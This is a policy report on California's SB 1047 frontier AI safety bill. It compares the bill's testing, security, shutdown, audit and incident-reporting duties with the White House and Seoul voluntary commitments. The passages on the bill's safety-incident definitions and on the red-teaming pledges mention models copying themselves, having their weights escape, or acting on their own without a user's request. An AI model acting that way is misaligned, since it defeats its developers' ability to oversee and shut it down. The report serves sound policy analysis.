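# SB 1047 as codification of AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

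## The bill, the pledges and the claim that one codified the other

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The Legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Wiener argued throughout that the bill would hold the largest AI companies to what they had already promised to do. Such a promise is a voluntary commitment, meaning a public pledge about a company's own conduct that no statute requires it to make or keep. Codifying the commitment means making it a statutory duty.

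The White House commitments are eight pledges on AI safety, security and trust that the Biden administration announced with seven companies on 21 July 2023. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and others joined later. In the Seoul commitments, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 16 companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, which are written policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them.

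### What the bill would have required

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (April 2024), gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples. Because "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, the bill relied on the amount of computation used to train a model, and later versions added the cost of that computation. Under the final version, a "covered model" was initially one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

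No publicly released model had been trained with 10^26 operations when Wiener introduced the bill. The largest had probably used about a tenth of that. He explained the threshold to the Senate Judiciary Committee by saying that average performance rises predictably with the computation used in training, but performance on any single task is harder to predict. Nobody could therefore rule out, without testing, that the next, larger generation would have some hazardous ability that its predecessors lacked.

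Testing for catastrophic risk aims to find such abilities before the public or a criminal does. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations, describes two parts of this testing. Dangerous capability evaluations test what harmful things a model could do, such as mounting a cyberattack or manipulating people. Alignment evaluations test whether the model is inclined to use its abilities for harm. Companies were already doing some of this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the company had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before release, and that outside experts had helped with red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do harmful things. Much of that red-teaming dealt with false statements, hateful content and disinformation,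 and only the part about weapons came close to the catastrophes SB 1047 addressed.

The bill called those catastrophes "critical harms". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text, included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model acting with little human supervision in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did the same. Other harms of comparable gravity counted too. The model had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm, and harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere were excluded.

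The bill would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a "safety and security protocol", a written plan that the developer had to follow and publish in redacted form. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state's Attorney General could have sued over violations. Developers would not have needed a licence to train or release a model.

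### From outline to veto

Senator Scott Wiener published an outline in September 2023, less than two months after the White House announcement. It was SB 294, an "intent bill", which states what the Legislature means to do and invites comment before the full legal text exists. According to his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, companies at the frontier would have had to disclose which risks they tested for and how they would respond to signs of danger. A reviewing body would have assessed the disclosures, and companies would have faced "strong liability" for damage from foreseeable risks. The press release described SB 294 as among the first attempts at broad regulation of AI and did not mention the White House commitments.

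The pledges were already part of the debate when SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Scott Wiener's office noted that several large developers in California had made voluntary commitments, including on cybersecurity and safety evaluations. The press release also used the word "codify", but applied it to the best practices that a new federal consortium on AI safety was expected to develop rather than to the companies' commitments.

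The Senate approved an early version by 32 votes to 1. The bill then went through two rounds of substantial changes in the Assembly, the Legislature's other house. In June the Assembly's privacy committee removed an exemption for developers who could reasonably rule out, in advance, that a model would have hazardous capabilities. Its amendments also required outside audits from 2028 and allowed a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, to adjust the computation thresholds from 2027.

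Most of the August changes favoured the companies. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, presented them as a response to industry, academic and open-source groups. The bill's successive versions, collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), show that Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and replaced a certification under penalty of perjury with an ordinary statement of compliance to the Attorney General. But he also brought the audits forward to 2026. Developers now owed "reasonable care" instead of the earlier "reasonable assurance", a change that Andrews, in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, counted among the relaxations. Reasonable care is the legal standard of what a careful developer would do in the circumstances, and a court decides whether someone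 has met it.

The Assembly passed this version on 28 August by 49 votes to 15, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day by 29 to 9. Wiener's office announced these counts on the day, and later tallies differ by a vote. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

Wiener introduced the bill after the White House commitments but before the Seoul ones, so the original bill cannot have codified the Seoul text, although later amendments could have drawn on it. The June version required a developer to send its safety plan to a state office. The final version also required it to publish a redacted copy, which resembles the Seoul promise to publish frameworks, but the resemblance does not by itself show where the drafters got the idea. For most of the bill, the Seoul pledges support only the weaker claim that by the summer of 2024 many companies had promised things similar to what a pending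 bill already contained.

### How Wiener put the claim

Legislative staff were already making the argument in April, when the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted four of the White House pledges and concluded that the companies the bill would regulate had "committed to implementing similar safeguards". In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), dated 20 May, Wiener cited companies' current practice as well as their promises: "The testing being done today would substantially meet the requirements of SB 1047." Promises and current practice support the argument in different ways, because a company may not do everything it has promised and may not have promised to continue what it does.

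In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), called the requirements "not onerous". One reason it gave was that the required risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". The committee made this comparison only for the risk assessments, and it took no position on whether the companies followed the procedures they described.

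Wiener made this claim most fully in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter of 1 July to the startup investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, both critics of the bill. He wrote that the large labs "have already publicly committed to perform this safety testing", and he cited the White House commitments by name. He also answered the objection that the bill would drive companies out of California, arguing that a requirement to do testing they had already agreed to do could hardly push labs to leave.

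But in the same letter, Wiener described the bill as doing more than giving old promises legal force. He wrote that SB 1047 "clarifies what steps need to be taken" and makes the commitments "and other important safety requirements" a matter of law. Clarifying a vague promise means choosing one reading of it, and the company that made the promise may have had a looser reading in mind. The "other" requirements are, on the plainest reading, requirements beyond the pledges. One may be the ability to shut a model down, which Wiener listed as a precaution in addition to testing. He said only of the testing that companies had committed to it.

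OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Scott Wiener on 21 August to oppose SB 1047, and he replied the same day. The press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), says that the bill "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing", namely test large models for catastrophic risk. A week later, on the day of the Assembly vote, his claim was no longer limited to testing and read as a description of the whole bill. His office quoted him in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* calling SB 1047 a "light touch" measure that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". He used the same words after the final Senate vote, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

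Industry groups had rejected the codification claim from the start. In the spring a coalition of trade associations told the Senate that SB 1047 was "more far-reaching than anything seen to date in voluntary commitments", a passage that CalMatters preserves. Its stated reason was that the bill covered customers who merely fine-tuned someone else's model. Later amendments addressed much of that complaint by setting fine-tuning thresholds, so the coalition's objection does not settle whether the final bill went beyond the commitments. The April finding by Senate staff that the safeguards were "similar", which supports Wiener's side, does not settle it either. The staff were reading a draft with a different legal standard and different filings, so the comparison has to be made again with the text that the Legislature passed.

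### Three claims in one

The slogan that SB 1047 codified existing commitments runs together three claims:

- The bill's duties were the same as the ones companies had already accepted.
- The law added only enforceability, so that a company which broke its word would now answer to the state.
- The added burden was therefore small for any company that meant to keep its promises.

Wiener's statements often move from one of these claims to the next, but one can be true when another is false. Even if every duty in the bill had a counterpart in some pledge, the law could still have added more than enforceability, because someone other than the company would then decide what the promise meant and whether the company had kept it. Even if enforceability were the only addition, the burden could still be heavy, since a company that is happy to promise careful testing may be much less happy to defend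 its idea of "careful" in court. Conversely, a duty that no company had ever promised might be easy to meet. A law would also bind developers that had signed no pledge, and the argument from existing promises does not apply to them.

If the companies were going to do these things anyway, it is not obvious why California needed a law. Wiener answered in the July letter that voluntary commitments "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures". He was blunter after the veto. A statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, quoted him as saying that such commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". The two parts of his case are consistent if the companies were keeping their promises in 2024 but could not be relied on to keep them later. If they were already falling short,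 the case for a law is stronger, but the assurance that it would add little to their burden is weaker.

This report therefore tests the three claims separately. It compares the pledges with the final bill, item by item, to see whether they contained the same duties. To see whether the bill would have added only enforceability, it examines who would have judged a developer's precautions and what the Attorney General could have done before anyone was hurt. The burden is harder to measure because the bill never took effect. The best evidence is what the companies objected to and how well they kept their pledges when no law required it.

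## What the companies had promised

The AI companies made their promises in two short documents that appeared ten months apart. In the White House commitments, they mainly promised to test their models, protect them and report on them. In the later Seoul commitments, they also promised to stop if they could not make a model safe enough. Both documents left most of the decisions to the companies.

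### The White House commitments

The eight pledges of July 2023 appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies promised to:

1. test models through internal and external red-teaming;
2. work toward sharing information about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, both with one another and with governments;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run it) from hackers and insiders;
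4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to tell whether audio or images are AI-generated, such as watermarks;
6. publish reports on what models can and cannot do, and on suitable and unsuitable uses;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop frontier systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The first pledge is the most detailed. For each major public release of a new model within scope, the companies would draw on independent experts and give "significant attention" to five areas. They would test whether the model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop, obtain or use, and whether it helps people find or exploit weaknesses in software. They would also look at what the model can do when connected to other systems and tools, whether it can copy itself, and whether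 it causes societal harms such as discrimination. The pledge sets no minimum amount of testing and no standard a model must meet. The companies described model testing as "an open area of scientific inquiry".

The companies also did not promise to act on a bad test result. If a company had found that its new model could help someone build a biological weapon, the sixth pledge would have required it to report on its safety tests, except for anything it judged irresponsible to disclose. None of the eight pledges would have required it to hold the model back. The White House wrote in its preamble that companies have a duty to check that their products are safe before releasing them, but the companies' list contains no such promise.

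The third pledge also has a gap, because it covers only unreleased weights. The White House's announcement added that companies should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called this line "a gaping hole" (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Once weights are public, other people can remove a model's safeguards. Meta had released its Llama 2 model the week before, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day.

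Where the pledges mention particular models, a scope clause limits them further, to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. The pledges therefore did not cover models already on the market. Tim Fist, also of CNAS, pointed out that they left out new models that merely equalled GPT-4, and probably specialised systems as well. It is unclear what "current" means. If it refers to July 2023, every later model more powerful than GPT-4 is covered. If the frontier moves with each release, only a model more powerful than all its rivals is covered, and a company in second place could release a very capable model without having to red-team it or report on it.

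The eight companies that joined in September 2023 signed a different clause. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the pledges about particular models cover any model more powerful than the signing company's best one. Even a company well behind the frontier would have had to test its next flagship model. But this version gave companies more room for judgement, because red-teaming had to address the five areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

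### Pledges meant to last until regulation

Two passages in the July document bear most directly on codification, and they express the views of different parties. In the preamble, the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and added that managing AI's risks would take new laws and enforcement. That was the administration's view, and companies did not commit to it by signing the pledges.

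The other passage is in the list of commitments itself, where the companies state that they "intend" the pledges to remain in effect until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprinted the list, including this sentence, but left out the White House's preamble. In the same post, Anna Makanju, the company's vice president of global affairs, said the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the discussion of new laws for highly capable AI. When the second group of companies signed in September, the White House called the pledges a "bridge to government action".

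This expiry clause is better evidence for Wiener's case than the preamble, because the companies agreed to it. They expected regulation of the same subjects and presented their pledges as a stopgap. But they did not agree to support any particular law, and a regulation can cover "substantially the same issues" while imposing much stricter duties. The clause also does not specify whose regulations would count. The White House's preamble mentioned executive action, bipartisan legislation and an international code of conduct, but not state law.

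In the meantime the voluntary pledges had no enforcement terms, but breaking them could still have had legal consequences. Within days of the announcement, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, identified an indirect route to enforcement through the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The commission can act against unfair and deceptive business practices, and it has sometimes treated a broken public promise as one.

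### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 21 May 2024. They promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. They also affirmed shortened versions of all eight White House pledges as "current best practices", so companies that had never signed the White House text, such as xAI and Mistral, took on its main points.

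The rest of the document consists of eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage risks, and paragraphs I to V describe how:

- I. A company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- II. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitors how close the model is to them.
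- III. It explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights.
- IV. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. Further development and deployment go ahead only if the company assesses that the remaining risk is below the threshold.
- V. It keeps investing in its ability to do all of this.

Paragraph IV also contains the strongest promise in either document. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The UK government's press release for the agreement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, featured this promise prominently.

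The second outcome, accountability, has only paragraph VI, under which the companies would keep to the first five paragraphs by setting up internal governance and assigning people and resources to the work. The third outcome is transparency. Under paragraph VII, companies report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII requires a company to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its models and its compliance with its own framework, so a company could satisfy it by saying that they take no part.

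The companies' discretion lies mostly in the thresholds. Each company sets its own, with "input from trusted actors", and then judges whether its model has crossed them. The companies accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the document does not define a "severe" risk or say how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a paper published a month after the summit, found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. They were increasingly defining thresholds by what a model could do, and it was unclear whether such thresholds kept the risk acceptable. A company with lax thresholds could keep the promise in paragraph IV and still release a model that most experts thought dangerous.

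Companies could also revise what they had agreed to without anyone else's consent. Their approaches "may evolve" because the science was still developing, but they had to explain any changes, and the reasons for them, publicly. This clause refers to the approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", so its wording covers even the promise to stop.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed" the most advanced models. The definition therefore covered a company that only caught up with the leader, which the White House text did not clearly do. The Seoul document has no expiry clause and does not mention later regulation, although some of the people quoted in the UK government's press release did. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the commitments.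 Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". Makanju, again speaking for OpenAI, instead praised their emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science".

### Firm promises and soft ones

A company promises more when it "commits to" a specific action than when it says it will "work toward" a goal, since almost any effort counts as working toward something. "As appropriate" is weaker still when the company decides what is appropriate. The examples below, ordered roughly from the firmest wording to the softest, show that outsiders may be unable to check even a firmly worded promise.

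| Wording | Promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| "commit not to" (Seoul) | Not to develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the thresholds | Little, unless the company publishes clear thresholds and its test results |
| "commit to publish" (White House) | Reports on all significant new public releases within scope | Whether a report exists and covers the listed topics |
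| "commit to establishing" (White House) | Bounties, contests or prizes for finding flaws, or coverage of AI in an existing scheme | Whether the scheme exists and covers AI systems |
| "will treat" (White House) | Unreleased weights as core intellectual property, with restricted access | Almost nothing |
| "work toward" (White House) | Information sharing | Whether the company has joined a forum, but not what it shares there |
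| "prioritize" (White House) | Research on societal risks | Published research, but not its priority within the company |
| "as appropriate" (Seoul) | Risk assessment before and during training | Very little, since the company decides when it is appropriate |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the signatories, but found that the White House text gives no "decidable criteria" for whether a company has done enough. It therefore broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators of its own, using wording from the text. It also noted that companies had promised public information only under the sixth pledge, on reporting, and that the White House had set up no way to monitor the rest. (The first pledge adds that the same reports will describe red-teaming and safety procedures.) A company may therefore have protected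 its weights very well without leaving any public evidence of it. In July 2023, Fist had asked for mechanisms through which companies could prove that they had met particular pledges, especially on security.

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because it has a deadline and results in a public document. It can be much harder to determine what the framework commits a company to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve published frameworks and concluded that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether companies had kept them.

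### Who signed, and who did not

When the California Legislature voted in August 2024, each document had 16 signatories. Apple had been the last to join the White House list, in July, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Nine companies were on both lists:

- Both documents: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
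- White House only: Adobe, Apple, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.
- Seoul only: G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

Wiener's phrase "the largest AI companies" fits the first group well, since it includes most of the American companies then building frontier models. The main American exception was Elon Musk's xAI, which had signed only the Seoul text. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had signed neither text. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed separate domestic commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strongly similar to the Seoul ones. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Seoul list in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), after Newsom had vetoed the bill.

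### The frameworks that already existed

Three signatories had written safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes these frameworks as the inspiration for the commitments made there. The companies interpreted much the same promise quite differently in their frameworks.

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its model Claude 2 at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but posed no real risk of catastrophe yet. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic promised to pause training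 if a model approached a level for which its security measures were not ready. It also promised not to deploy a level 3 model until expert red-teamers had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

Anthropic said that its deployment measures for level 2, such as publishing reports on new models and letting users flag dangerous outputs, overlapped substantially with the White House pledges. Those pledges had no counterpart to the promise to pause. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with a trust set up to help govern the company. This version remained in force throughout the debate on SB 1047. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced it in October, two weeks after the veto.

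OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, which the company presented as "one more way" of meeting its White House pledges. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if that risk was high or lower. An internal advisory group would make recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership could decide without the group, and only the board could overrule the leadership. The framework also provided for independent audits, as often as the advisory group or the company's leaders chose.

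Google DeepMind announced its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) defined "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Its wording was the most tentative of the three. The company called the framework "exploratory" and aimed to have it in place by early 2025. If a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

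The companies also planned to test at different intervals, all measured in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in training methods. OpenAI said it would test whenever effective compute more than doubled and Anthropic after every fourfold increase, while Google DeepMind was "aiming to" test after every sixfold increase. None of the companies gave an outside body the power to block a release.

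Most of the other Seoul signatories had not published a framework when the Legislature voted, but their deadline was not until February 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, and more than half of those frameworks dated from that year.

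## Which of the bill's duties matched a pledge

The table below compares SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it, with the two joint sets of pledges that companies had already made. Most of the bill's duties are in section 22603, which applies to developers. Section 22604 applies to operators of large computing clusters, and section 22607 protects whistleblowers.

A "close match" means companies had promised to do the same task for much the same purpose, even if the bill described it in more detail. A "partial match" means a pledge covered the subject but left out something that changes what a company would have to do. The table excludes promises that individual companies made in their own safety frameworks.

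| Duty in SB 1047 | Nearest pledge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification: 22603(a)(1) | White House 3 and Seoul III: protect unreleased weights | Close match |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown: 22603(a)(2) | Seoul IV: do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay too high | No match |
| Write and follow a safety and security protocol: 22603(a)(3)–(4) | Seoul I–IV and VI: a safety framework, with staff responsible for it | Close match |
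| Publish the protocol, with redactions: 22603(a)(7) | Seoul opening paragraph and VII: publish the framework, with exceptions | Close match |
| Test for critical harms before use or release: 22603(b)(1) | White House 1 and Seoul I: red-teaming and risk assessment | Close match |
| Keep test records that let others repeat the tests: 22603(b)(2) | White House 6: public reports that cover safety evaluations | Partial match |
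| Make a model's actions traceable to it: 22603(b)(4) | White House 5: watermarks or similar for audio and images | No match |
| Add safeguards, and do not use or release a model that still poses an unreasonable risk: 22603(b)(3) and (c) | Seoul III and IV: keep risks below the company's thresholds or stop | Partial match |
| Hire an outside auditor every year from 2026: 22603(e) | White House 1: external red-teaming. Seoul VIII: explain any outside role | Partial match |
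| Send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance: 22603(f) and (h) | Seoul VII: report publicly on how the company carries out its commitments | Partial match |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours: 22603(g) | White House 2: work toward information sharing | Partial match |
| Check customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model: 22604 | None | No match |
| Protect whistleblowers: 22607 | None | No match |

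### Testing, planning and security

The bill matched the pledges most closely on testing. A developer would have had to assess whether a covered model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". The companies had already promised the White House that they would test whether their models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, which are also the main critical harms in the bill. The bill left out bias and discrimination, which the pledges included, but it applied to more uses. Whereas the White House pledge covered major public releases, the bill covered any use beyond training the model, evaluating it or complying with the law, so a developer that used a new model internally would have had to test it first.

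The pledge was stricter than the bill on outside testing. The White House signatories had promised to draw on independent experts for red-teaming, but the bill would have let a developer do all its pre-release testing in-house, as long as it took reasonable care.

The safety and security protocol is close to the safety framework that companies had promised in Seoul. Both set out how a company tests its models, how it reduces the risks and who is responsible. The bill required more detail:

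- The protocol had to explain how the tests dealt with later modifications, such as fine-tuning or the removal of safeguards.
- It had to describe when the developer would shut a model down and how the developer could change the protocol itself.
- It had to state its requirements objectively enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them.

The Seoul text contained a weaker version of the last requirement, under which it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. But the bill did not require thresholds, which were central to the Seoul commitments, so a developer could have met its duty with a protocol that had no capability levels.

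The bill's publication duty also closely matched a pledge. A developer could have redacted whatever was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. In Seoul, companies had promised to withhold sensitive commercial information only if disclosing it would do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society. The bill had no such balancing test, so it arguably protected trade secrets better than the pledge did. It was stricter about government access. The Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted protocol, while the Seoul signatories had promised only to share further details with trusted parties "as appropriate". They gave their home governments as examples, which the Seoul text defines as national governments, so California was not among the examples.

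On cybersecurity, the White House signatories had promised to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. The bill would have required reasonable protections against unauthorised access, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers. The pledge was in some ways more specific, since it included limiting access to staff who needed it and running a programme to detect insider threats. The bill's supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* stressed that developers could decide how to achieve adequate security. The bill also covered misuse and unsafe modification, which the White House pledge on weights did not mention.

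A later comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found much the same overlap. *Toward a Federal Framework* examined nine sets of rules and commitments for frontier AI, including SB 1047 and the Seoul text. All nine included a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. All but one, a proposal by Anthropic, also included security measures.

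### Promises that the bill turned into different duties

SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from using or releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. In the Seoul commitments, companies also promised to hold back a model that was too dangerous, but each company set its own threshold. Unreasonable risk is a legal standard, so a developer could not have relaxed it by rewriting its own protocol.

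An earlier version of the bill required developers to "refrain from" releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. In its June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a dictionary definition of "refrain" and concluded that the bill arguably required developers only to try their best. The committee replaced the phrase with an outright prohibition. It did so four weeks after the Seoul summit, but the reason it gave was that the verb was vague.

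The Seoul promise was still broader in one way, because it covered development as well as deployment, while the bill's ban exempted training and evaluation. A developer would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a dangerous model, but the bill did not forbid it from continuing to train one.

An audit examines the company, unlike the external red-teaming that companies had promised, which examines the model. The bill would have given the auditor access to unredacted documents and required an assessment of whether the developer had complied with all of section 22603. The audit report would have had to list any violations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The developer would then have published a redacted copy. The closest promise, in paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, did not require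 outside involvement.

OpenAI (2023) had gone further than either joint document by promising independent audits in its Preparedness Framework. But those audits were meant to ensure that the company reported its test results accurately, which is narrower than a yearly check of its compliance with a law.

The Legislature also weakened the audit when it brought the start date forward. Under the June version, a developer would have needed an accredited auditor's certificate before using or releasing a model. The final version dropped the certificate, so an auditor could have criticised a developer but not blocked a release.

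For test records, the pledge and the bill each required something the other did not. The White House signatories had promised a public report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. The bill would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was available plus five years, but not publish them.

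In *Guide to SB 1047*, one of the more favourable descriptions of the bill, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that transparency was the main thing it added to existing law, and that "we" would get to examine and replicate the safety test results. The final text supports his general point about transparency, because developers would have had to publish their protocols and audit reports, but it gave the public no right to see the test records.

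The bill's statement of compliance resembles the Seoul promise to report on how a company carries out its commitments, but the Seoul promise set no schedule and required no signature. Under the bill, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement every year and another within 30 days of a model's first use or release. The statement had to describe the critical harms the model might cause and how the officer had checked compliance. It also had to assess the risk that the company's protocol, even if staff followed it, would fail to prevent those harms.

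The bill's duty to report incidents was stricter than the corresponding pledge. The White House signatories had promised only to "work toward" sharing information, and could do much of this by joining an industry forum. The bill would have required developers to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Safety incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on a model, a model acting on its own without a user's request, and unauthorised use of a model to cause a critical harm. An incident counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, but nobody had to have been hurt.

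### Duties without a pledge behind them

Under the bill, a "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping every copy of it, modified or not, that the developer controlled. The nearest pledge is the promise in Seoul not to deploy a dangerous model, but withholding a model is a different task from switching off one that thousands of customers already use. The bill therefore required developers to take into account, as appropriate, whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

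The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down but did not list the conditions for doing so. Each developer had to describe those conditions in its protocol and follow the protocol as written, so its own description would have become binding.

The shutdown duty was among the most disputed parts of the bill. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected that other developers would hesitate to build on a model that someone could shut down. Amendments partly addressed her objection. The June version had already excluded modified copies outside the developer's control, and the final version also excluded copies of the original model outside its control. The original developer therefore would not have needed the ability to shut down a copy that another company ran itself from public weights. Companies renting access to a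 model on the developer's servers would still have depended on the developer, as they do without any law.

CSIS found that the shutdown duty went well beyond anything negotiators had considered for the European Union's AI Act. None of the later bills CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York included a shutdown duty.

The bill's attribution duty slightly resembled one of the pledges. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions, and any critical harm that resulted, back to the model. The White House signatories had promised watermarks or similar markers that could identify the service or model behind a piece of audio or video. Such markers can help people check whether a recording is genuine, but they would not help an investigator find out which model had carried out a cyberattack, because the pledge covered neither text nor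 computer code.

Section 22604 would have applied to businesses that run computing clusters with fast enough internal connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform the 10^26 operations that marked a covered model. When a customer used enough computing power to train such a model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was and how it paid, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using.

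Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power on this scale, and all three had signed both sets of pledges, but neither set mentions checks on customers. SB 1047's list of customer records, which runs from credit card numbers to "virtual currency wallet" addresses, comes almost word for word from a January 2021 executive order. In that order, the Trump White House directed the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud providers would verify the identity of foreign customers, to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. The bill applied the list to domestic customers too, but only if they used enough computing power.

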